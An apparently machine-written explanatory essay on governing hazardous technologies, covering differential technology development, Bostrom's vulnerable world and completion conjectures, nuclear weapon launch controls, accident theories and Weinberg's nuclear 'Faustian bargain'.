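# Can dangerous technologies be acceptable under responsible governance, and can safeguards arrive before them?

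## The two questions and the terms they need

Some technologies could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they failed. A society that wants their benefits has two main ways to make them tolerable. It can govern them responsibly, through rules, inspection and careful conduct. It can also try to have protective technology ready before the danger arises.

Quantum computers, which calculate using quantum-mechanical effects, are a good case for testing both ideas. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter he wrote as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to crack nearly all the encryption that the world relied on when he wrote. The first question is whether a society may have such machines if it governs them well. It might, for example, license a few laboratories to run them and punish anyone who reads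 other people's secrets. The second question is whether quantum-safe encryption, which can withstand attack by a quantum computer, can be ready first. Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others as racing to put it in place before the machines become powerful.

The two questions need different evidence. Whether governance is enough depends on who runs the machines, what they want and how often their rules fail. Whether protection comes first depends on when someone hostile gets a capable machine and when enough of the world has changed its encryption. Few cases are as simple as this one, where engineers could foresee the danger well in advance and the protection acts directly on the harm.

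### Hazard, risk and the people in between

The *hazard* of a technology is the worst it could do, regardless of who holds it. A quantum computer, for example, could expose almost every secret protected by current encryption. Even the designers of a technology can misjudge its hazard. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but the actual blast was 15 megatons.

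*Risk* is the likelihood and size of the harm, given the people, rules and safeguards in place. A warhead is the same hazard in a guarded bunker as in the hands of a thief, but the risk is much greater with the thief.

Those people and rules are part of a *socio-technical system*, which is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. For example, DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order, is a technology. Its socio-technical system also includes the firms that sell DNA online, their customers, and the screening that should catch an order for part of a dangerous pathogen.

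A *holder* is any state, company, laboratory or person able to use the dangerous technology. Holders can be small. Sandberg mentions He Jiankui, who carried out heritable gene editing in humans without state oversight. The number of holders also depends on physics. The world has been somewhat lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials that are expensive to refine, because, as Sandberg points out, nothing known in advance ruled out a chain reaction from household ingredients.

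*Responsible governance* means the rules, oversight and conduct intended to keep a dangerous technology from causing catastrophe. For example, a rule might require a review board to approve any experiment to make a virus more transmissible. Research policy uses the phrase more broadly. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* links the responsible governance of science to Responsible Research and Innovation, a movement concerned with far more than catastrophe. In both senses, "responsible" describes an aim, and governance with excellent aims can still fail. The *reliability of responsibility* is how rarely it fails, expressed as the chance of failure per holder of the technology per year.

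A *safeguard technology* lowers the risk from another technology, as quantum-safe encryption does for quantum computers. Sandberg's term is "safemaking", and he includes technologies that modify the dangerous one, limit its harm from outside, or serve as less risky substitutes for it.

### Where differential technology development comes from

Differential technology development means changing the relative timing of technologies so that those that lower risk come before those that raise it. In China's Warring States period, the followers of Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to withstand attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg suggests that this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others.

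The term "differential technological development" goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Later authors write "technology" instead of "technological". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the passage and comments on it. Bostrom thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, one breach could end humanity. People can still influence the speed of development and perhaps its sequence, so Bostrom proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies",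 above all those that lessen the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

Nielsen objects that this gives up on bans too quickly. He compares a ban to a lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, largely by making them too expensive to develop. He further objects that the definition doesn't settle which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technology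 development.

Bostrom restated the idea in 2019, replacing "implementation" of dangerous technologies with "development". Slowing development also restricts research, which could continue freely under a policy that slowed only implementation.

The fullest academic treatment, *Differential technology development* (2022), began as a preprint in October 2022. Sandbrink and Hobbs wrote it with Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg. They took their model from climate policy, where support for low-emission technologies has reduced the harm from other sources of energy. Responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. They proposed looking at the whole portfolio and using some technologies to reduce the risks from others. According to their announcement, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, they had considered calling this "responsible innovation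 sequencing" or "differential progress", and they saw some merit in treating methods and institutional design as technology too.

Their claims became more modest in revision. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented a "principle" of responsible innovation, under which it may be beneficial to delay technologies that increase risk. In the version last revised in December 2023, the principle had become a "consideration" that helps generate options but does not replace broader governance. That version included *halting* risky technologies as well as delaying them, which is partway to Nielsen's position on bans. The peer-reviewed article in *Science and Public Policy*, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), kept the option of halting but changed the approach's name. The approach requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and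 to alter its timing, and all three abstracts describe both as "sometimes" viable.

Sandberg's chapter draws on the same work. He credits the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though it dates from 2002. He mainly emphasizes speeding up safeguards, because he thinks increasing funding for desirable research meets less resistance than limiting risky research.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three meanings of "slowing down" a technology. Differential technology development is mainly about the first, the order in which a hazard and its safeguard arrive. A ten-year delay to all research would postpone both equally and leave their order unchanged. Development in many small steps can help for another reason, because it gives people more chances to notice what is coming.

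### The technology completion conjecture

The timing of a dangerous technology matters much more if humanity cannot refuse it forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a reason to doubt that it can. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually gain all the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them.

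The conjecture concerns capabilities, meaning what people become able to do. Several technologies may lead to the same capability, so a society that refuses a particular device may still gain that capability through another. Bostrom expects people to reach neglected capabilities by some indirect route, or later, once general progress has made the direct route so easy that very little effort is needed.

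He acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop the one technology that leads to it, even though they could and other research continues. A permanent ban would have this effect. The conjecture therefore assumes that no such ban succeeds on anything important, so it cannot serve as independent proof that such bans fail.

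The forum's wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, gives a stronger version that is harder to defend, in which *all* technological capabilities allowed by physics are eventually obtained. Sandberg notes that resources and time are finite, and that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting and limits the claim to *significant* capabilities, or to a civilisation's ability to get one if it needs or wants it. It may be only one person or a small group that wants it. He also grants that early choices shape which technologies people have for a time, but under the conjecture they do not do so in the long run.

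His historical examples are not strong evidence. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters came some centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. These are successes chosen in hindsight, and ideas that never came to anything are much harder to collect. Both also took a very long time, and a conjecture with no date is consistent with any delay, including one far too long for a safeguard to arrive in time.

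Sandberg has a better argument, which he calls the unilateralist curse. Suppose any one of many actors could introduce a technology, and each judges separately whether doing so would be good. Even if all of them mean well, their judgements will vary, and the chance that at least one gets it wrong approaches certainty as their number grows. The argument assumes that the actors cannot coordinate or pool what they know, so it is strong for a technology that thousands of small laboratories could develop and much weaker for one that only a few large organisations can build.

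Even if the conjecture is true, people can have a capability without using it, and Bostrom allows that the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the social, legal and cultural frameworks around them. Two histories can end with the same technologies but differ greatly in how long people face a hazard without protection. Some orders are impossible, since telescopes require clear glass. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so Sandberg considers their order highly contingent.

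He writes that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. His own footnote complicates this. Inoculation against smallpox is documented in China from 1549 and may go back several centuries further, to the Song dynasty. If it does, a form of inoculation existed before Columbus sailed but protected no one in the Americas. In terms of risk, a safeguard *arrives* only when it is deployed widely enough to work.

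### How long governance has to hold

If no safeguard will ever arrive, responsible governance has to last as long as the hazard does. If one is coming, governance may have to last only until the safeguard is in place, which can be far easier. For example, if a system of controls had a constant 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance of it failing within ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. The chance of the same controls failing within sixty-nine years would be slightly more than one half.

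A hazard arrives when someone who would cause the harm first gains access to the technology. As long as governance prevents that, the hazard has not arrived, even if many careful laboratories have the technology. If governance fails before the safeguard is ready, there is an *exposure gap*, which is the time between the hazard's arrival and the safeguard's. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote of a similar "period of vulnerability" between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. If only trustworthy laboratories have a quantum computer that can break current encryption for some years, everyone else can still use those years to replace their encryption.

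The same reasoning applies to AI. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or its developer may delay deployment until further controls are available. But AI systems keep changing. Let *a* be the typical time between deployments of important new capabilities, and *r* the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If *a* is smaller than *r*, the next change can be in use before the response to the last one is complete. Protection may still be adequate if the changes are small or the safety margins are wide. But temporary restrictions can continue indefinitely, because each new capability needs its own assessment and response.

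Some hazards may never get a safeguard. *Defensive acceleration*, the attempt to speed up defensive technologies, could in principle allow a world with light regulation of AI to avoid catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against all weapons of mass destruction, although they might well remove some of the risks. A good defence against one hazard shortens the governance needed for that hazard but not for the others. Anyone who defends a dangerous technology by arguing that it needs only temporary governance has to name the safeguard that will make governance unnecessary, and give some reason to expect it.

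## Where the risk of a technology lies

Temporary governance is useful only if it can keep the risk low in the meantime. That depends on where the risk comes from, and debates about this often treat three different claims as one.

The *neutrality claim* is that a technology's risk depends only on how people use it. The *joint claim* is that risk depends on both the technology and the institutions around it. The *ungovernability claim* is that some technologies would be too dangerous under any institutions people could realistically have.

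Let R(*d*, *i*) be the risk from technology *d* under institutions *i*, which include the people, rules and incentives. R depends only on *i* if the neutrality claim is true, and on both *d* and *i* if the joint claim is true. The ungovernability claim is that for some *d*, R(*d*, *i*) is higher than a society should accept under all realistic *i*. The joint claim and the ungovernability claim can both be true, because a technology can be much safer under good institutions than under bad ones and still be too dangerous under the best.

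### Laptops, aeroplanes and dams

The computer scientist Andrew Ng defends the neutrality claim for AI. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025) compares AI to a laptop. People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, but he doesn't consider the laptop itself safe or unsafe. He thinks the same is true of AI because it is a general-purpose technology with many applications. He prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety", and he wants to eliminate harmful applications such as nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes.

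Ng accepts that the risk of some technologies comes from their construction. An unsafe aeroplane, for example, has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. He also wants safe cars, dialysis machines and power plants. His aeroplane example suggests testing any technology by asking how much risk would remain with a careful, well-meaning user. A technology with many applications can still fail this test. Manufacturers have had to recall some laptops, for instance, because their batteries caught fire. Whether an AI system does what a careful user intends depends on how its developers built it.

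A technology can also do harm when it works as intended and people use it responsibly. In *Technology, Complexity, and Risk*, Burns and Machado (2010) give the example of Egypt's Aswan Dam, completed in 1971, which was built to control the Nile flood, irrigate farmland and generate electricity. The irrigation canals became a breeding ground for snails that carry schistosomiasis, a disease of the liver, intestines and urinary tract. The dam also held back the silt that had fertilised the fields, and as a result much of its electricity had to go into making fertiliser.

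The sociologists Burns and Machado hold a version of the joint claim. They say the rules of a socio-technical system include those about what the technology is for, who may own or operate it, and who gets the results. They take the idea of highly beneficial but hazardous systems, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control, from the political scientist Todd La Porte. Good design, operating codes and standards can make such a system low-risk even though the hazard remains.

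Two cases test this. The locks on American nuclear weapons changed the arrangements around the hazard but not the hazard itself. Bostrom's thought experiment about "easy nukes" varies the technology and keeps the institutions fixed.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order and a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

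Wiesner listed four things that such a lock might achieve:

- stop a single psychotic individual from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

He thought the available locks would probably stop a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. For full protection against seizure, the locks would need further development so that a weapon destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass them.

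The amount of control also depended on whether a distant headquarters or the American officer guarding the weapon had the number. Wiesner noted that if the officer had it, the weapon would be as ready for use as without a lock, and under the same control.

He offered this as reassurance because the military resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Wiesner estimated that engineers could finish installing the locks by August 1964, but the work took until about 1976.

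The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in US silos. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover it, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he alleged that the Air Force had installed the locks but set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former secretary of defense, had believed the locks were working and was outraged when Blair told him.

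According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), Blair thought the Air Force had worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unintended launch. The Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the technical manual in force in June 1973, in which the code switches on the launch panel are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone does not settle what crews did during a launch, but Blair added that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, only one for turning the switch that enabled the missiles. The best evidence is a passage he quoted from the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to the passage, the command could prevent an unauthorised launch only by first removing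 the enable code from the launch centres and then installing new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

There is therefore good evidence that, until 1977, crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The claim about the eight zeros is less certain, because it rests on Blair's reading of the manual and his own experience, and the Pentagon denies it. The two sides may partly be disagreeing about whether a setting that never changes counts as a code.

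The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin raised a different objection. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he pointed out that Blair had confused PALs with use-control systems. A PAL is part of the weapon, while a use-control system regulates the missile that carries it. A thief who took the warhead off a missile would bypass the missile's controls but would still have to get past a PAL.

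Bellovin overstates his case when he also argues that PALs were meant to deal with the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by American forces, and Bellovin himself mentions the danger of a desperate junior officer on the West German front. But he is right about the terms, so the story of the zeros is, strictly speaking, about launch controls, not PALs.

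The lock supports the joint claim, whatever it is called. Before 1977 the lock and its code were in the same room, so the lock did little to stop the crew. Afterwards the crew needed a code from outside. The warheads were just as powerful, and the crews did not have to become more trustworthy. The improvement required both new hardware and a new rule about who held the code.

Minuteman also counts against the neutrality claim. Blair quotes a 1962 manual warning crews that one particular alarm meant about half the conditions for launch had been met, and that a single error or further malfunction could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. A careful crew could respond correctly and still be in danger because of how engineers had built the missile, like the skilled pilot of Ng's unsafe aeroplane.

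### Easy nukes

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that scientists in the 1930s or 1940s discovered an easy way for anyone to make nuclear weapons from common materials. Governments, courts and police forces are the same as in reality. Bostrom expects the results would have been horrendous. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, a barrier that the thought experiment removes.

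In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates how much of the barrier to making nuclear weapons was the cost of energy. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost around $50,000 at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The United States made one of its thermonuclear bombs for even less, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. The energy is cheap, and the world is protected because nobody knows an easy way to make the nuclear material.

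In the thought experiment, only the technology changes, and that turns a world that survived into one that probably would not. If the neutrality claim were true, a change in technology alone would not matter. Some people will always choose to use the bombs, and the technology determines how much harm they can do. It therefore matters even if, as a believer in neutrality could reply, using the bombs is still a human choice.

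Bostrom uses the example to explain a broader hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely, so that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

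Bostrom leaves open that a society with near-perfect policing and reliable global governance might survive even easy nukes, so they are ungovernable only if such institutions are unrealistic. People who agree on every fact about the bomb can therefore still disagree about whether it is ungovernable, because they disagree about whether near-total surveillance is possible. They can also disagree about whether surveillance would be worth the loss of freedom. Nielsen would like to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and he sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to do so.

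Sandberg looks at past bans on technologies and finds that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities that are hard to monitor, when people have strong incentives to get it, or when many parties are involved. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code was too easy to move across borders. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because states could restrict access to materials and key components. None of the bans Sandberg examined prevented every violation, and if nuclear weapons were easy to make, each violation could destroy a city.

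The thought experiment does not show that any such technology exists, and Nielsen treats whether one does as an open question. He describes an opposing view, the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. One version is that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, but has come to doubt it.

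The absence of disaster so far is weak evidence that the world is friendly. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain covered by a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to suspect that one could spread across the planet. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start such a fire with a little oxygen and an intense spark.

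### Can organisations run hazardous systems safely?

The thought experiment depends on a few people wanting to cause destruction. Organisations can also cause disasters that all their members are trying to avoid, and researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent such disasters.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack, and operators can't easily pause the process or find another way to do it. When a complex system is also tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before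 anyone understands them.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water.

Perrow thought that organisations faced a dilemma in such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. Adding safety measures does not necessarily help. Burns and Machado report that even better regulation can make a system more complex and create new risks. By calling accidents in these systems "normal", Perrow meant that they follow from the system's structure, not that they are frequent. He concluded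 that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His argument that these technologies are ungovernable does not assume that anyone has bad intentions.

If Perrow is right, well-run systems of this kind will continue to have serious accidents, often beginning with several small failures. His argument would be weaker if many such systems ran for decades without serious accidents, or if investigations usually traced accidents to plain neglect or to one large failure.

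La Porte and Paula Consolini came to a more hopeful view in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They belonged to a group that studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious failures, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that authority in these organisations changed with the situation. In routine work, people followed the normal hierarchy. When operations became intense, decisions moved to the people with the most relevant skill, even if they ranked lower. In emergencies, everyone had a rehearsed role. If organisations can switch between these patterns, they can escape Perrow's dilemma. The group also found that these organisations trained constantly, had several people check the same thing, and rewarded people for reporting mistakes.

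This *high-reliability* school predicts that organisations will keep serious failures very rare for as long as they maintain these practices. A serious accident in an organisation that had all of them would count against this prediction. Researchers must decide which organisations qualify before they look at the accidents. Otherwise, they can always conclude afterwards that an organisation was not really a high-reliability one. Perrow's theory has the same weakness, because his supporters can describe any system with a good record as lucky or less complex than it looked.

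Even if the high-reliability school is right about aircraft carriers, its findings may not apply to every dangerous technology. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft constantly, and they learn quickly when something goes wrong. Nobody can practise a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the same way. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to favour Perrow's.

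The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that both sides confuse safety with reliability. A system can be unsafe even if every part does what its designers specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because its software shut down the engines too early. The sensors were known to produce a false signal when the landing legs unfolded, and the software followed its instructions in treating that signal as a landing.

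In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from lawmakers and regulators down to managers, operators and machines, has to keep the level below within safe limits. This requires accurate feedback and a correct understanding of the level below. Accidents happen when someone fails to act, acts wrongly, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

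Minuteman fits this description well. The launch panel could work perfectly and still not enforce the requirement that crews get outside permission to launch. If Blair's account is right, McNamara could not correct the problem because he believed the locks already enforced that requirement.

Leveson's approach predicts that analysts can find missing limits and bad feedback before an accident. The best test is whether her methods find dangers in advance that older methods miss. Explaining past accidents is much weaker evidence, because analysts with hindsight can almost always describe a limit that would have prevented the accident. If accidents kept happening in systems that analysts had examined thoroughly and whose operators had followed their advice, that would be evidence against Leveson's view and for Perrow's.

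### How safe conduct decays after success

A safe organisation may become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described people at work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if they cross the first, the work becomes unbearable if they cross the second, and accidents happen if they cross the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both tend to move towards the third. They feel the pressure of money and effort every day, but often cannot see how close they are to an accident.

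Having several layers of protection can make this worse. If one layer fails or someone skips it, the others still prevent an accident, so people conclude that layer was unnecessary. Several groups may reach this conclusion independently, each relying on protections that the others have already weakened.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how engineers and managers dealt with damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but after the first damaged seals came back from a successful flight, engineers analysed the problem and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights returned with more damage, the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called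 this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that managers had mostly followed the official procedures, rather than knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule, and that each successful flight seemed to confirm their judgement.

Blair writes that Minuteman crew members regularly slept on duty, although a safety rule required two people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. The Air Force ignored the sleeping. It then wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one person sleep. Strategic Air Command installed the new launch panels to compensate for having only one person awake. The Air Force recognised that it was relaxing a rule and added a protection, but crews had already been breaking that rule for years without one.

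Because of drift, ten years without an accident may mean that an organisation is careful, or that it has moved closer to danger without reaching it. Drift can also raise the chance of failure over time, so assuming a constant yearly chance can be too optimistic for governance that has to last for decades.

### What follows from the joint claim

The joint claim justifies judging a technology together with its holders and rules. It implies that a large hazard alone is not enough to reject a technology, since the risk may still be low. It also implies that changes to the technology and to institutions are both worth considering, and that sometimes both are needed, as with Minuteman's new panels.

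Good institutions may not be enough to make a technology acceptable. Better governance may halve the risk from easily made nuclear weapons and still leave an unacceptable chance of catastrophe. Supporters of a particular technology need to say which institutions they have in mind, how low those institutions would bring the risk, and why anyone should expect them to exist and last.

A good safety record does not automatically pass to a new holder, because it reflects how a particular organisation runs the technology. Another country could buy the same aircraft carrier without getting the training and habits of its original crew.

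A new technology may have no record at all. Burns and Machado mention the contraceptive pill, which raised deaths from blood clots among women who took it from 5 to 30 per million. The increase was so small that it became visible only after millions of women had taken the pill. Society could learn from that experience and adjust, but it can't rely on learning this way when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

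Burns and Machado also stress that most people cannot decide individually whether to accept the risks of such technologies, because governments and other organisations decide for them. Those decisions include whether to develop a technology at all. Anyone who argues for keeping a dangerous technology under responsible governance therefore has to compare that with not having the technology, not only with having it under worse governance.

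## The argument that responsible governance makes a dangerous technology acceptable

Philosophers distinguish a technology's *acceptance*, meaning that people tolerate it, from its *acceptability*, meaning that it is morally justified. The two can differ because people sometimes tolerate a technology that nobody could justify to them, and sometimes refuse one that would benefit them. Showing that a technology is acceptable therefore requires a moral argument, not just a survey showing that people accept it.

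Taebi (2016) points out in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that policymakers assessing a new risk tend to look at whether people accept it. This can hide moral problems, particularly if the risk crosses borders or falls on later generations. His test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. A poor district might agree to host such a repository in return for jobs. It would have accepted the risk, but it may have had no better offer, and the people living there in five hundred years would not have consented.

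Taebi proposes combining the two kinds of analysis through *wide reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their moral principles and background beliefs, and revise whichever seems least convincing until all three fit together. Taebi wants governments to consider public opinion as part of this process, but it would not settle the result.

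### What could justify the risk

A technology passes cost-benefit analysis's test of *net benefit* if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, object that such methods usually overlook justice, fairness and autonomy. The economist Allen Kneese, who had long practised cost-benefit analysis, raised a similar objection in *The Faustian Bargain*. He told the US Atomic Energy Commission that the method could not decide whether the country should depend on nuclear power. The benefits were much easier to quantify than the hazards, so they could seem more real. The method also assumes that it does not matter much who gains and who loses, but the losers from nuclear power might live many generations later.

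Requiring consent is difficult because if every exposed person had a veto, one refusal could stop all road traffic. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He allows an exception only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all get to use the roads. Because Hansson's condition includes fair distribution, a large total benefit does not justify imposing a risk on someone who gets nothing in return.

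Reversibility matters because nobody knows all the effects of a technology before people use it. Ibo van de Poel concludes in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that society should treat the introduction of such a technology as an experiment on itself. He adapts the ethics of medical research into sixteen conditions, which include increasing the scale gradually, monitoring the effects and being able to stop. Harm should also be reversible or, failing that, compensated. These rules are sensible for self-driving cars, but a technology that could end a civilisation cannot meet the condition on harm, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

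The last test is whether there are *alternatives*. A risk can be worth taking when it is the only way to get a benefit people need, but it may no longer be justifiable once something safer provides that benefit.

### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973 and shared patents on several of the first nuclear reactors, made the classic argument that good governance can justify a dangerous technology. In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, published in *Science* in 1972, he wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. In return, society had to be more vigilant than it was used to and maintain unusually long-lived institutions. In the *Preface* to a volume in Weinberg's honour, his colleague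 Spiewak describes the bargain as an exchange of institutional stability for energy.

Nuclear reactors need responsible governance because their fuel stays dangerous after shutdown. According to Weinberg's 1979 article *Nuclear Energy*, a large reactor contains 15 billion curies of radioactivity, about as much as accompanies the decay of all the uranium dissolved in the oceans. This radioactivity can't be switched off and only fades with time. A week after shutdown, the fuel still gives off 8,500 kilowatts of heat and can melt if nobody cools it.

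Weinberg spent much of the 1970s working out what the institutions should look like. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978), he imagined a thousand American reactors in clusters of ten, on isolated sites with a total area of about 5,000 square miles. The version in the journal *Energy* adds resident international inspectors and what he called the "immortality of the operating entities". Somebody has to look after a damaged plant even if the company that ran it goes bankrupt after the accident.

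Companies that only generated nuclear electricity would run the clusters. In 1979, 27 of the 41 American utilities with nuclear plants had only one reactor, and Weinberg doubted that such small operators could keep the necessary skills and memory of past mistakes. He wanted nuclear operators to be an elite. The superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about $40,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 for the pilot of a transatlantic Boeing 747.

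Weinberg also wanted to teach the public about radiation, perhaps by putting a detector in every house near a plant. This remedy aims mainly at public acceptance. When he considered how often accidents like Three Mile Island might happen, he worried less that people would be hurt than that they would be "scared out of their wits". Isolating reactors and staffing them better would make them safer as well as more popular, but public fear and actual danger are different problems, and he often moves from one to the other without saying so.

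### The argument in five premises

Suppose someone argues that a particular *regime*, meaning a set of rules and the institutions that enforce them, would make a dangerous technology acceptable. The argument needs five premises:

1. Under the regime, the risk is low enough.
2. The regime binds every holder.
3. The regime lasts as long as the hazard.
4. The regime's own costs are tolerable.
5. No safer substitute gives the same benefit.

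Whether a risk is "low enough" or "tolerable" depends partly on consent and fairness. A risk that is low enough for people who chose it and share its benefits may be too high for people who did not choose it and do not benefit. Kneese concluded that technical experts could not legitimately make this judgment about nuclear power and that Congress should make it openly. A decision by Congress would give American voters a say, but not people in other countries or people born centuries later.

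### Is the risk low enough?

Governance can make each installation safe and still leave too much risk overall. In 1975 a study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, estimated the chance of a meltdown that released at least a few thousand curies at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Weinberg calculated that a hundred reactors would have such an accident about once every two hundred years, but ten thousand would have one every two years. That is more than the world would tolerate, even though each operator could reasonably think its own plant safe.

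The estimate might also be wrong, and Rasmussen thought it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. After Three Mile Island, Weinberg suspected that the study's estimate of the chance of such releases was too low, because it left out the combination of closed valves and operator errors that occurred there. The chance of a deliberate attack is even harder to estimate, and Kneese asked how anyone could calculate the actions of a fanatical terrorist.

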